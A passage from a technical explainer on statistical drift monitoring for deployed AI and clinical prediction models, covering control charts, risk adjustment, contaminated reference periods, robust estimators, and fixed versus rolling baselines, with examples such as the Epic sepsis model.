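| Decline in one group | 33 errors in 440 (7.5%) | 18 errors in 60 (30%) | 10.2% |

In the second row, the classifier performs as well as before on both kinds of cases, but the overall error rate has risen to 13% and the alarm will sound within about four weeks. In the third row, the classifier has become much worse on difficult cases, but fewer of them arrive, so the overall error rate barely changes. A Shewhart chart would take several hundred weeks on average to raise an alarm.

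*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) splits a change in average error into one part due to the case mix and another due to changes within groups. The case-mix part is the change that would have occurred if every group had kept its old error rate. In the third row, the new mix at the old error rates would have produced 45 errors, or 9.0%, so the mix lowered the error rate by 1.0 point, while the decline on difficult cases raised it by 1.2 points. The paper's method tests whether any subgroup has had a large decline from either cause. The user sets the smallest group and the smallest decline worth finding, so that negligible changes don't cause alarms.

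If the team knows in advance which groups matter, it can give each its own baseline. A separate chart for difficult cases, with a baseline of 20% and 60 cases a week, has a limit of about 35.5% and would detect the rise to 30% in about six weeks. However, more charts produce more false alarms, and each chart needs enough reference data.

Detecting a change in one clinician requires that clinician's own baseline, because a shared baseline can mislead. In the FAMOS study, Luis and colleagues charted each clinician's acceptance of the AI's findings against the trust's 70% average. One clinician's line rose close to the upper limit, which they describe as consistent with growing over-reliance on the AI. But the line would also rise for a clinician who had always accepted 80%, because the chart adds up the difference from 70% at every case.

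Some performance measures depend on the mix of cases, even if the model treats each kind of case as before. One is precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. In the commit study, the frozen detector's precision on Claude Code commits rose from 2.8% to 32% as these commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8% of the total. Horikawa and colleagues point out that precision can rise this way even if the detector ranks cases no better, so an old precision baseline could hide a real decline.

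### Risk adjustment

Separate baselines become impractical when cases differ in many ways at once. Comparing surgeons raises the same problem, since a surgeon who takes the sickest patients will have more deaths than an equally skilled colleague. Risk adjustment deals with this by comparing each patient's outcome with the outcome expected for that patient.

*Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* (Wittenberg, 2022) uses records of 6,994 heart operations at a UK hospital from 1992 to 1998. The first two years, with 2,218 operations, are the reference period. Each patient has a risk score that combines factors such as age and diabetes, and a logistic regression fitted to the reference data converts the score into a predicted probability of death within 30 days. This probability is 2.5% for a score of 0 and 20% for a score of 30.

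The simplest chart adds up observed minus expected outcomes. A death at an expected risk of 2.5% moves the line up by 0.975, and a survival moves it down by 0.025. At an expected risk of 20%, the steps are 0.8 up and 0.2 down. If patients die at the expected rates, the steps cancel out over time, whatever the mix of high-risk and low-risk patients.

Wittenberg uses a CUSUM with a different score for each patient:

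W = y × ln Q − ln(1 − π + Qπ)

Here y is 1 for a death and 0 for a survival, π is the expected probability of death, and Q is the factor increase in the odds of death that the chart should detect. With Q = 2, a death adds 0.67 for the patient at 2.5% risk and 0.51 for the patient at 20%. A survival subtracts 0.02 for the first patient and 0.18 for the second. The chart adds up these scores as the weekly classifier's CUSUM does. *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, cites a comparison in which these scores did better than observed minus expected in nearly all cases.

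For an AI system, the outcome can be an error instead of a death. In the second row of the table, the expected and observed numbers of errors are both 65, so a risk-adjusted chart shows no excess. In the third row, the chart shows six more errors than expected every week. The team should still look at the unadjusted error rate, because 65 wrong answers do more harm than 50 even if the classifier is no worse.

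Risk adjustment doesn't remove the dependence on the reference period. The expected probabilities still come from that period, and the control limit usually does too, since it is calculated for a particular mix of patients. Wittenberg examined more than 100,000 scenarios and found that a change in the mix could almost double the expected number of false alarms, even with risk adjustment. Mixes with lower average risk tended to give more false alarms.

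### Risk adjustment in the FAMOS study

Luis and colleagues applied the same kind of chart to the outputs of the two X-ray tools. They did not have true diagnoses for this part, so they checked whether each tool reported a finding more or less often than expected. For each finding, a logistic regression fitted to baseline cases predicted the chance of a positive output from the patient's age and sex. One chart was designed to detect a doubling of the odds of a positive output, and another a halving. To set each chart's alarm limit, they simulated 5,000 runs with no change and chose a limit that gave about a 5% chance of a false alarm.

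The analysis covers 898 X-rays from one trust. Most findings were stable. One tool reported diffuse upper airspace opacity more often than expected and reported aortic arch calcification and unfolded aorta less often. The other tool reported mediastinal mass more often than expected.

These four alarms are weak evidence of drift. Luis and colleagues did not correct for the number of charts, and 80 charts with a 5% false alarm rate would give four alarms by chance on average. They adjusted only for age and sex, so a change in how sick the patients were could also set off an alarm. For example, airspace opacity is a common sign of pneumonia, which is more frequent in winter.

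The platform also checked the images themselves and flagged 78 of the 898 as unusual. Most of these had real problems, such as poor positioning, so the check is useful for finding bad images. But the number flagged doesn't measure drift, because the threshold was set near the 90th percentile of the same 898 images. A threshold set this way would flag nearly a tenth of almost any collection.

The study did show that the platform can run inside a hospital network, where results appeared on the dashboard after 20 seconds on average. But the platform deleted raw data after 30 days, and the researchers lost the other trust's image and output data before they could analyse them. A hospital that plans to use live data as a reference has to save the data before they are deleted.

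### Alarms without labels

Luis and colleagues monitored how often the tools gave a positive output, which can change without any loss of accuracy. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a method called D3M that tries to sound only when accuracy has probably fallen. It works in three steps:

1. Train the model with a final layer that produces a range of plausible predictions for each case as well as a single best one.
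2. Draw a small sample from held-out data and generate many alternative sets of predictions for it. For each set, calculate the share of cases in which it disagrees with the model's best predictions, and record the highest share. Repeat this with many samples to get a baseline distribution.
3. In live use, calculate the same figure for a batch of new cases of the same size. Sound the alarm if it exceeds, say, the 90th percentile of the baseline distribution.

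Disagreement should rise when the model receives cases it predicts with low confidence, so a change in the inputs that leaves its confidence high should not set off the alarm.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where accuracy is known to fall. With batches of 50 cases, it detected the decline 69% of the time for heart disease records from different hospitals, 74% for a new set of everyday photographs, and 99% for tissue slides from different hospitals. An older method, Detectron, achieved 82%, 83% and 96%, but unlike D3M, it needs the training data after deployment. The heart disease result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points.

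They also tested D3M on hospital records, using models that predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. Another model, trained on patients aged 18 to 52, became much worse as the share of older patients grew, and D3M detected this about as well as the best alternative methods.

D3M's false alarm rate is correct only if ordinary live cases resemble the held-out data. If the developers removed incomplete records from that data, D3M may raise an alarm as soon as such records arrive. Even with a perfect reference, a threshold at the 90th percentile gives about five false alarms a year with weekly checks. D3M's guarantees also depend on assumptions about the kind of change. Like an alarm on the inputs, D3M can miss concept drift, so it doesn't replace an occasional check against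 labels.

### Testing the candidates on past data

A team with labelled history can test the candidate references before choosing one. This is called backtesting:

1. Set aside at least a year of labelled cases that none of the candidate references includes.
2. Calculate the baseline and control limit from each candidate.
3. Replay the year unchanged and count the alarms. Investigate them, since some may be real.
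4. Plant a decline of known size. To raise the error rate from 10% to 13%, for example, turn one correct prediction in 30 into an error from a chosen week onward. Repeat with different starting weeks, and with declines in only one group.
5. Compare the false alarms and the detection delays.

Suppose the weekly classifier has an error rate of 9% in the summer half of the year and 11% in the winter half. The normal approximation gives the average results that a team would get from many such replays. The planted decline adds 3 points and begins in the first week of a season:

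| Reference | False alarms per year | Delay from start of summer | Delay from start of winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data (4%) | 51 | 1 week | 1 week |
| Summer only (9%) | 2.5 | 4 weeks | 1 week |
| Winter only (11%) | 0.04 | 25 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Whole year (10%) | 0.4 | 11 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Same season last year (9% or 11%) | 0.07 | 4 weeks | 5 weeks |

The training data give the shortest delays only because the alarm sounds nearly every week. Islam and Mohammed saw a similar effect in their simulation. The old rule appeared to catch more real declines when seasonality was strongest, partly because it flagged 27% of all healthy observations. To compare delays fairly, the team should first adjust the alarm limits so that every candidate reference has about the same false alarm rate.

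The winter reference rarely gives a false alarm, but it can miss a decline for half a year. A team that counted only false alarms would choose it. The FAMOS study also didn't measure how quickly the platform would detect a decline, because it replayed past X-rays without adding any artificial ones.

One replayed year is too short to measure a rate of 0.07 false alarms a year. The team can create many artificial years by shuffling weeks within each season, although this removes any slow trend. The planted decline also has to be of a kind the alarm is designed to detect. Turning correct predictions into errors doesn't change the inputs, so an alarm that doesn't use labels cannot detect it. To test D3M, the team would have to change the cases themselves, as Nguyen and colleagues did when they mixed in older patients.

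## What happens when the system was already failing during the reference period?

If the system was already performing badly in the data used for a backtest, the planted decline comes on top of an existing one, and you can't see this in the results. An alarm that uses this degraded baseline will sound only if performance gets even worse.

Suppose the weekly classifier ought to make 10% errors, but a fault in the software that prepares its inputs raised the rate to 12% before anyone started monitoring. The reference period gives a baseline of 12%. The standard error is now 1.45 points, so the control limit is 16.4% instead of 14.0%. The normal approximation gives these average waits until an alarm:

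| True error rate | Baseline 10%, limit 14.0% | Baseline 12%, limit 16.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12 weeks | 740 weeks |
| 13% | 4 weeks | 78 weeks |
| 14% | 2 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 15% | 1.4 weeks | 5 weeks |

A chart with the correct baseline would detect the existing fault in about 12 weeks. A chart with the degraded baseline sounds an alarm at 12% only by chance, and it takes a year and a half, instead of a month, to detect a further rise to 13%.

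A CUSUM is better at detecting the further rise. With a baseline of 12% and its limit adjusted to keep the false alarm rate about the same, it detects a steady 13% in about 18 weeks, compared with 4 weeks with the correct baseline. But it can't detect that 12% was already too high either.

Collecting more reference data doesn't help, because a full year at 12% gives a very precise estimate of the wrong number.

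### Bad throughout, or getting worse

If the error rate was 12% for the whole reference period, the weekly figures scatter around 12% as they would around any other rate, so they show no sign of trouble. The classifier is stable, but at a high error rate, like the orange juice factory that spoiled a fifth of its cans.

*EWMA control charts in statistical process monitoring* (Zwetsloot, 2016) describes an institute that offers courses and counted the brochure requests it received through its website each week. In week 15 somebody changed the site's headings, its rank in search engines dropped, and requests fell. The institute reversed the change in week 19. A chart that averages recent weeks raised an alarm in week 17. If the institute had used weeks 15 to 19 as its reference period, the low numbers would have become the baseline.

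A system that gets worse during the reference period is easier to find. Suppose the classifier's error rate climbs steadily from 10% to 14% over a year, and the team uses that year as its reference. The baseline is again 12% and the limit 16.4%. Probably no week that year exceeds the limit, in which case checking each week against it would not reveal the problem. If the true error rate stays at 14% once monitoring begins, the alarm takes about 16 weeks to sound, compared with 2 for a baseline of 10%.

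The team could have caught this by comparing the start of the year with the end. The first quarter averages 10.5% and the last 13.5%, a gap of more than five standard errors. This check costs almost nothing, and every team should do it before fixing a baseline. (A rolling baseline can absorb a decline after monitoring has begun, as *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) found with a monitor for AI agents.)

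### How a few bad weeks widen the limits

When the system was failing for only part of the reference period, the effect on the alarm depends largely on how the team calculates its limits. Suppose a classifier's true error rate was 10% in nine weeks of a twelve-week reference period and 18% in the other three, when a fault was present. The average is 12%.

The formula used so far gives a limit of 16.4%. Each bad week has about an 83% chance of exceeding it, so the review will probably find at least two of the three. Once the team has traced the fault and removed all three weeks, the baseline returns to about 10%.

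Many teams instead calculate the limits from the observed spread of the weekly figures. This is reasonable because performance often varies between weeks by more than the sampling error, as it did for the detector of AI-written code. But the bad weeks widen the observed spread, raising the standard deviation from 1.3 points to about 3.9 and the limit to 23.7%. None of the bad weeks comes near that limit, so the review doesn't flag any of them. Statisticians call this masking. If the same fault returned after monitoring began, the chart would take roughly 2,000 weeks on average to raise an alarm.

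Charts of single values often estimate the spread from the differences between each point and the next. If the three bad weeks are consecutive and in the middle of the period, only two of the eleven differences are large, and the limit is about 19.4%. This is better than 23.7%, but the chart would usually still miss weeks at 18%.

### Why bad reference data can cause more false alarms

The classifier in this example is back at 10% when monitoring starts, but its baseline is 12%. If the chart also had a lower limit, the usual formula would put it at 7.6%, and a healthy classifier would fall below that about once every 25 weeks. These alarms are worth checking, because a run of surprisingly good weeks can mean that the baseline is too high.

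Alakent and Mutlu (2016), in *Application of Robust Estimators in Shewhart S-Charts*, simulated a stronger version of this effect. Their chart monitors the spread of the measurements within each sample, and they designed it to give a false alarm about every 370 samples. They then contaminated the reference data by giving each observation a 20% chance of coming from a distribution with a standard deviation up to four times the normal one. At four times, false alarms came every 78 samples. With skewed contamination instead, they came every 38.5 samples.

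Both limits of this chart are multiples of the estimated standard deviation. Contamination inflates the estimate, which raises both limits, so ordinary samples can fall below the lower one and cause false alarms. The chart also takes longer to detect real problems. At the highest level of the first kind of contamination, it needed 481 samples on average to detect a 40% increase in the standard deviation. It raised alarms about six times as often when nothing had changed as it did after that increase.

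An error-rate chart with only an upper limit cannot produce extra false alarms in this way. It just becomes less sensitive.

### Robust estimators

A few bad observations cannot distort a robust estimator much. The simplest example is the median. In the twelve-week reference period with three bad weeks, the mean error rate is 12%, but the median is about 10.6% on average. With a baseline of 10.6%, the usual limit is 14.7%, and the alarm detects a rise to 13% in about 8 weeks. That is twice as long as with the correct baseline but far shorter than the 78 weeks it takes with the mean.

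The breakdown point of an estimator is the largest share of the observations that can be replaced with arbitrary values without pushing the estimate arbitrarily far off. Park, Kim and Wang (2019) calculated it for small samples in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*. With 12 observations, the median withstands five bad values. The Hodges-Lehmann estimator, which is the median of the averages of all pairs of observations, withstands three. The mean and the standard deviation withstand none.

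Park and colleagues also simulated what one bad value does to a control chart. They drew ten groups of five observations with a true standard deviation of 1, so three standard deviations, the distance used to set the limits, should be 3. They then added 10 to one of the 50 observations. The usual method estimated this distance at about 4.2. A method based on the median distance from the median (the MAD) gave 3.1, and one based on the median difference between pairs of observations (the Shamos estimator) gave 3.2.

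Robust estimators are less precise than the mean and standard deviation when the data are clean. In the same simulation without the bad value, the Shamos estimator's mean squared error was about a third larger than the standard deviation's, and the MAD's was 2.6 times as large as the standard deviation's. A median needs about 57% more data than a mean to reach the same precision, which matters for a team already short of reference data.

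Schoonhoven and Does (2013), in *A robust Xbar control chart*, get around this by using the robust estimator only to clean the data:

1. Measure the spread within each group by its interquartile range, the distance between the quartiles. Discard the highest 20% and the lowest 20% of these ranges, and average the rest.
2. Set provisional limits from this average, and remove the groups outside them.
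3. Screen the individual observations in the remaining groups in a similar way.
4. Calculate the final estimate from what is left, with the ordinary standard deviation.

The method was nearly as precise as the ordinary one on clean data and much better on contaminated data. The third step suits measured quantities, such as the error of a blood pressure forecast. The weekly classifier is either right or wrong on each case, so a team can only screen whole weeks. The team also has to check the weeks it removes, because an ordinary winter week belongs in the baseline.

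The kind of contamination also matters. According to *A robust Phase I exponentially weighted moving average chart for dispersion*, most published estimators that are precise on clean data, or robust at all, protect against either scattered bad observations or a lasting shift, but not both. A month-long fault is a lasting shift, while careless labelling produces scattered errors. At the highest level of scattered contamination in Alakent and Mutlu's results, even the best robust combination was still very slow, cutting the delay from 481 samples to 288.

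All these methods assume that most of the reference data are good. If seven of the twelve weeks were bad, the median would come from the bad weeks, and screening might remove the good ones as outliers. *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* (2026) shows that contaminated reference data are common, citing a widely used Yahoo dataset in which 122 of the 259 series contain anomalies in the part meant for training. The paper's detector still gave useful results when 20% to 30% of its reference windows were contaminated, though accuracy fell noticeably. None of these tests used reference data that were mostly contaminated.

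### A hospital model with no alarms in a year

*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) charts the performance of a model that predicts the results of blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood. The model is meant to spare low-risk patients the test. It ran at Amsterdam UMC from October 2021 to September 2022 and made predictions for 3,035 emergency visits. Doctors didn't see the predictions, so the model could not influence the outcomes used to score it.

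The AUC averaged 0.78 over the twelve months and ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. No month fell outside the control limits, and Schinkel and colleagues concluded that performance was stable and that the model needed no recalibration.

The control limits appear to have been calculated from the same twelve months they were used to assess. Schinkel and colleagues describe them as a function of the mean and variation in the data, and mention no separate reference period. Textbooks call this a Phase I analysis. It can show whether some months differed from the others, but a model with a steady AUC of 0.60 would also have passed.

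The chart was also insensitive. Since the month at 0.68 raised no alarm, the lower limit can't have been above 0.68. An average month had about 250 visits and 34 positive cultures, which gives a standard error of about 0.05 for the AUC. Sampling error alone would then put the lower limit near 0.63, and if the true AUC had dropped to 0.70, the chart would have needed nine or ten months on average to detect it. The monthly swings are about what chance would produce, so the data are consistent with a stable model, but they don't rule out a moderate decline. (The paper gives the monthly AUC a standard deviation of 0.02. Twelve values that include 0.68 and 0.86 must have one of at least 0.038, so the published figure may be a standard error.)

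Schinkel and colleagues also compared the average AUC of 0.78 with the range of 0.75 to 0.81 from their earlier validations in several groups of emergency patients. This is much better evidence than the chart that the model was working, because the earlier results came from outside the monitored year. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the model picks out the rare positives, was 0.41, compared with 0.19 to 0.38 before. Some of that improvement may come from the higher share of positive cultures, which was 13.4%, compared with 11.5% in the training data.

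Their argument about calibration is weaker. They take a stable Brier score of 0.10 as a sign that the model's probabilities are accurate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. But a model that gave every patient the same risk of 13.4% would score 0.116.

### The Epic sepsis model

Schinkel and colleagues had good validation results to compare with. In 2018, Epic, a large American supplier of health records software, released a model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. The hospitals that bought the model had Epic's results to compare with, but these turned out to be a poor guide.

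*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of these patients went on to have sepsis.

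Much of the gap came from the labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and left out alerts that came after the clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. But an alert is of little use after the doctor has ordered treatment, so the Michigan definition is more relevant to a hospital.

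The result also varied between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found a pooled AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external results ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

The Michigan data date from 2018 and 2019, so the model was weak there almost from its release, without necessarily having declined. A hospital that used its first months as the reference period would have centred its chart on 0.63 and seen no alarm as long as the model stayed that bad.

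Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. These results may be somewhat too favourable, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. The researchers found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which makes a large bias of this kind less likely.

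In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model, and 95 had the new one. The 2021 result is therefore out of date for the current product but still relevant to many hospitals.

### An absolute floor

The most direct protection against a degraded baseline is an absolute floor, a minimum level of performance that the team sets before deployment. The original Epic model at Michigan would have failed an AUC floor of 0.75, however stable its performance was. The team should choose the floor before it sees any live results, or it may be tempted to pick one that the system already meets.

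For an error rate, the floor is a maximum. Suppose the weekly classifier may make at most 11% errors and the team has four weeks of labels. If the team rejects the classifier only when its error rate is significantly above 11% (at the 5% level), the observed rate has to exceed about 12.1%, so a classifier with a true error rate of 12% will pass more than half the time. If the team instead requires the rate to be significantly below 11%, a 12% classifier will almost never pass, but a good classifier with a true error rate of 10% will fail about 59% of the time. With a year of labels, both mistakes become rare. Until then, the team has to decide whether to require evidence that the classifier is good enough before accepting it, or evidence that it isn't before rejecting it. A hospital should probably require evidence that it is good enough.

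The floor also has to specify what the team measures and how. Wong, Currey and colleagues scored the new Epic model in two main ways. The AUC was above 0.80 at all four sites when they counted each hospital encounter once. It was 0.72, 0.76, 0.79 and 0.83 when they counted every prediction made during the stay, so three of the four sites would have missed a floor of 0.80. The outcome definition matters just as much, since the original model would have met a floor of 0.75 with Epic's own labels.

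A floor cannot detect a decline that doesn't cross it. If the floor is an error rate of 11%, a classifier's error rate could double from 5% to 10% without crossing it. A floor on overall performance can also miss a failure in a small group of cases. So a floor is best used alongside a baseline from past performance.

### Comparison with validation results

If nobody has agreed on a minimum acceptable performance, the team can compare performance during the reference period with the results of earlier validation studies, as Schinkel and colleagues did. A large gap suggests that something went wrong between the study and the live system, such as a laboratory value arriving in different units.

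This comparison cannot detect a fault that the validation shares. A hospital that copied Epic's definition of sepsis might well have reproduced Epic's figures and concluded that the model was fine. Results from other hospitals are also only a rough guide. The new Epic model reached an AUC of 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, so it could fall to 0.83 there and still look normal next to the 0.82 measured at Michigan. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the model on its own patients, which would give the hospital its own standard.

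### An audit of the reference period

A team can also check the reference period directly by asking experts to label a random sample of its cases without seeing the system's answers. This is the best way to find errors that routine records miss, and it reveals a baseline that looks too good because staff failed to record errors at the time.

If the weekly classifier's true error rate is 12%, an audit of about 1,500 cases has an 80% chance of showing that it is above the expected 10%, with a 5% risk of a false finding. The audit takes specialists a lot of work, but a team only has to do it once for a fixed baseline. It also requires that the original inputs still exist. Schinkel and colleagues had trouble fully describing their patients because the software that ran the model did not store its input data by default.

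An audit measures the error rate, but the team still needs a floor or a validation result to judge whether that rate is acceptable. The experts may miss the same errors that the routine labels miss. An audit can also miss rare failures. If one case in 1,000 goes badly wrong, an audit of 1,500 cases has a 22% chance of including none of them.

If the audit shows that the classifier was at 12%, the team can repair it and collect a new reference period. If the repair will take months, the team can set the baseline at the validated 10% in the meantime. The chart will then correctly raise an alarm about every 12 weeks until somebody fixes the fault.

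## Should the baseline stay fixed or move with the system?

A team that has just repaired its classifier has a clear reason to replace the old baseline. Usually, though, change is gradual. Patients get older or customers change their habits, and the baseline describes current conditions a little less well each month. The team can keep the baseline fixed or use a rolling one, recomputed from recent weeks. A rolling baseline can hide a slow decline. In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a similar problem among researchers as "shifting baseline syndrome", in which each generation treats the fish stocks at the start of its own careers as normal.

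### The case for a fixed baseline

Suppose the weekly classifier's error rate starts at 10% and rises by 0.1 percentage points every week. With a fixed baseline of 10%, the alarm limit stays at 14.0%. The true error rate reaches that limit in week 40, but random variation will almost always push the measured rate over it sooner. On average, the alarm sounds after about 22 weeks, when the true rate is 12.2%.

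Now suppose the team uses the mean of the previous eight weeks as its baseline. Those weeks are between one and eight weeks old, so their mean trails the current error rate by

0.1 × (1 + 2 + … + 8)/8 = 0.45 points

The limit is at least 4 points above the baseline, so the true error rate stays more than 3.5 points below the limit, however high the error rate climbs. The alarm can go off only by chance, with a probability of about 0.7% a week. There is about a 70% chance of no alarm in the first year, by the end of which the classifier's error rate has reached 15.2%.

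A rolling baseline can miss a sudden decline too. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 13% and stays there, the chart has roughly an even chance of raising an alarm in the next eight weeks. After that, the baseline is also 13%, so the chart can no longer detect the decline. With the fixed baseline, the chart raises an alarm about every four weeks until somebody deals with the problem.

A gap between the baseline and the present helps. If the team skips the latest 26 weeks and averages the eight before them, the baseline trails by 3.05 points. For the first half-year of the decline, the baseline is still 10%, so the alarm sounds about as early as with a fixed baseline. The default gap in commercial tools can be much shorter. According to *Set up Drift Monitors*, the documentation for Arize's monitoring product, the default monitor compares the latest 72 hours with a moving baseline of two weeks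 of live data, delayed by three days. The midpoints of these windows are only eight and a half days apart, so a slow change makes little difference between them. Arize recommends a moving window for sudden drift and training data for gradual drift. Because of overfitting, training data are a suitable baseline only for alarms on the inputs.

### The case for a rolling baseline

A fixed baseline can become wrong even when the system works as well as ever. If a hospital permanently takes on more difficult cases, as in the earlier case-mix table, a chart with a fixed baseline will raise an alarm about every four weeks for as long as the classifier is in use, and staff will learn to ignore it.

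A fixed baseline also becomes too lenient if the system improves. Suppose better scanners cut the error rate to 7%. A later fault that raises it back to 10% would increase errors by about 43%, but this would still count as normal under the old limit of 14.0%. With a new baseline of 7%, the limit would be 10.4% and the alarm would go off in less than three weeks.

Adding new weeks of labels to the baseline makes it more precise, whereas a baseline fixed after four weeks keeps its original sampling error. *Cautious learning* (Zago and Capizzi, 2023) describes the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. An estimate that keeps learning varies less than a fixed one, but if a small early shift goes undetected, the shifted data bias the estimate.

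Several designs try to get the benefits of both. They differ mainly in which new data they let into the baseline.

### Self-starting charts

Douglas Hawkins introduced the self-starting CUSUM in 1987 for situations where nobody can wait for a long reference period. Lombard and Hawkins describe how it works:

1. Collect a few warm-up readings. Three are enough in principle.
2. When a new reading arrives, subtract the mean of all earlier readings and divide by their standard deviation. Call the result W.
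3. Convert W into a value that follows a standard normal distribution if nothing has changed. With n readings so far, including the new one, this value is U = Φ⁻¹(F(W√((n − 1)/n))), where F is the cumulative t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal one.
4. Add U minus the allowance to the CUSUM, and sound the alarm if the sum passes its limit.
5. Include the new reading in the mean and standard deviation, and return to step 2.

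The conversion in step 3 accounts for the uncertainty of estimating the baseline from so few readings. If the readings are normally distributed and nothing has changed, the false alarm rate is exactly what it would be with a known baseline, even after a very short warm-up.

The weakness is in step 5, which adds every reading to the baseline, including those taken after an undetected shift. If the error rate rises by 2 points after r good weeks, the running mean rises too, and after j more weeks the next week's rate exceeds it by only 2r/(r + j) points on average.

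The weekly classifier illustrates this, using the earlier allowance of 0.5 points and limit of 8.1 and ignoring chance and the conversion in step 3. If the error rate rises from 10% to 12% after a full year, the sum passes the limit in the sixth week, as it would with a known baseline. If the rise comes after ten weeks, the sum passes the limit in the eighth week. But if it comes after only five weeks, the sum climbs to about 7.1 points over the next 15 weeks and then falls. By then the running mean is 11.5%, and 12% no longer exceeds it by more than the allowance, so only chance variation would set off the alarm after that.

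An obvious improvement is to include only readings that look normal. *On Monitoring High-Dimensional Processes with Individual Observations* (Ebadi, Chenouri and Steiner, 2021) proposes a chart that does this for processes with many variables and few reference observations. It starts from robust estimates and adds a new observation only if it is within the limits. This keeps out large outliers but not small shifts. If the weekly classifier's true error rate were 12%, about 92% of weeks would still fall below the limit of 14.0% and enter the baseline.

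### Cautious updating

Checking readings one at a time gives little protection because a small shift is hard to detect from a single reading. Giovanna Capizzi and Guido Masarotto instead update the baseline only after a whole batch of readings looks normal. They released software for the method, *CautiousLearning*, in 2019 and published their journal article in 2020.

Knoth (2021), in *Controlling the EWMA S^2 control chart false alarm behavior*, explains the reason for updating the baseline. Raising the limit to make up for a short reference period delays detection, and adding good data later lets the analyst tighten the limit again.

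The procedure is as follows:

1. Calculate the mean and standard deviation from the reference period, and keep them fixed for now.
2. For each new reading, calculate its distance from the mean in standard deviations, and square it.
3. Add up these squares since the last update. If there have been d readings, compare the sum with 1.5d − 50.
4. If the sum is smaller, add all d readings to the reference data, recalculate the baseline and limits, and start a new count. Otherwise wait for the next reading.

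When nothing has changed, each square averages about 1, so the sum grows by about 1 per reading. The threshold grows by 1.5 per reading and overtakes the sum after about 100 readings. After a shift of δ standard deviations, the squares average 1 + δ². If the shift is more than about 0.7 standard deviations, the sum grows faster than the threshold, which tends to block the update.

This method works well against the creeping decline. For the weekly classifier, a rise of 0.1 point a week soon makes the squares too large, and on average the baseline never updates. A rise of a quarter of a point a year would be slow enough to pass the test after a little more than two years. Even without a decline, the first update would take about two years, so the method is more useful with daily readings than with weekly ones.

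Moderately small shifts are the problem for a moving baseline, which may well absorb them before the alarm sounds. Huberts, Goedhart and Does (2022), in *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning*, show that a shift of half a standard deviation passes the test for updating the baseline after about 200 readings. A Shewhart chart with 500 readings between false alarms needs 202 on average to detect the same shift. In the paper's simulations with 50 reference observations and charts designed for 370 readings between false alarms, more than 60% of Shewhart charts updated the baseline before sounding the alarm.

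However, updating with shifted data did not always make the chart worse. With 50 reference observations, the limit has to be 3.61 standard deviations above the mean to guarantee the false alarm rate. After a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, the first update comes after about 115 readings. With the larger sample, the limit only has to be 3.26 standard deviations above the mean. The shifted readings raise the estimated mean by about 0.17, so the limit ends up around 3.43 above the true original mean, still lower than before because the gain in precision outweighs the bias.

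This benefit disappears when the reference sample is large. With 500 or more observations, Huberts and colleagues found that updating often harmed detection, so they recommend keeping the baseline fixed and using a chart that averages recent readings. For smaller samples, they give rules for replacing the 1.5 and the 50 based on the sample size and the size of shift that matters. In an example with 340 torque measurements from a truck maker, a shift appeared soon after the 200th. The alarm sounded at the 255th measurement with the original settings, which never updated the baseline, and about 35 measurements earlier with the new ones. This is one series from one factory, and the rules apply only to the kinds of charts the researchers simulated.

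### The Drift Detection Method

A baseline can also move in one direction only. João Gama and colleagues published the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in 2004 for models that learn from a stream of labelled cases. It compares the current error rate with the best one so far:

1. After each case i, calculate p, the share of errors among all cases since the start, and its standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/i).
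2. Whenever p + s reaches a new low, store the two values as p_min and s_min.
3. If p + s rises to p_min + 2 × s_min, issue a warning and begin storing the new cases.
4. If it rises to p_min + 3 × s_min, declare drift. Train a new model on the stored cases and start the counts again.

This baseline does not rise as the system gets worse, because the stored minimum never goes up between restarts. After a year at 10%, a rise of 0.1 point a week would set off the alarm in about week 25, again ignoring chance.

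However, the longer a system's good record, the longer the alarm takes to go off, because p is an average over the system's whole history. After four good weeks, a sudden rise to 13% sets off the alarm in the fifth week, counting from the rise. After a good year it takes until the eighth week, and after three good years until the thirteenth.

Using the best level so far also makes the baseline depend partly on luck, as choosing the best of 13 four-week blocks did. DDM normally waits for 30 cases before it starts. A classifier with a 10% error rate has about a 4% chance of getting all 30 right. If it does, the stored minimum error rate and its standard error are both zero, and under the formula as written, the next error counts as drift.

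### ADWIN

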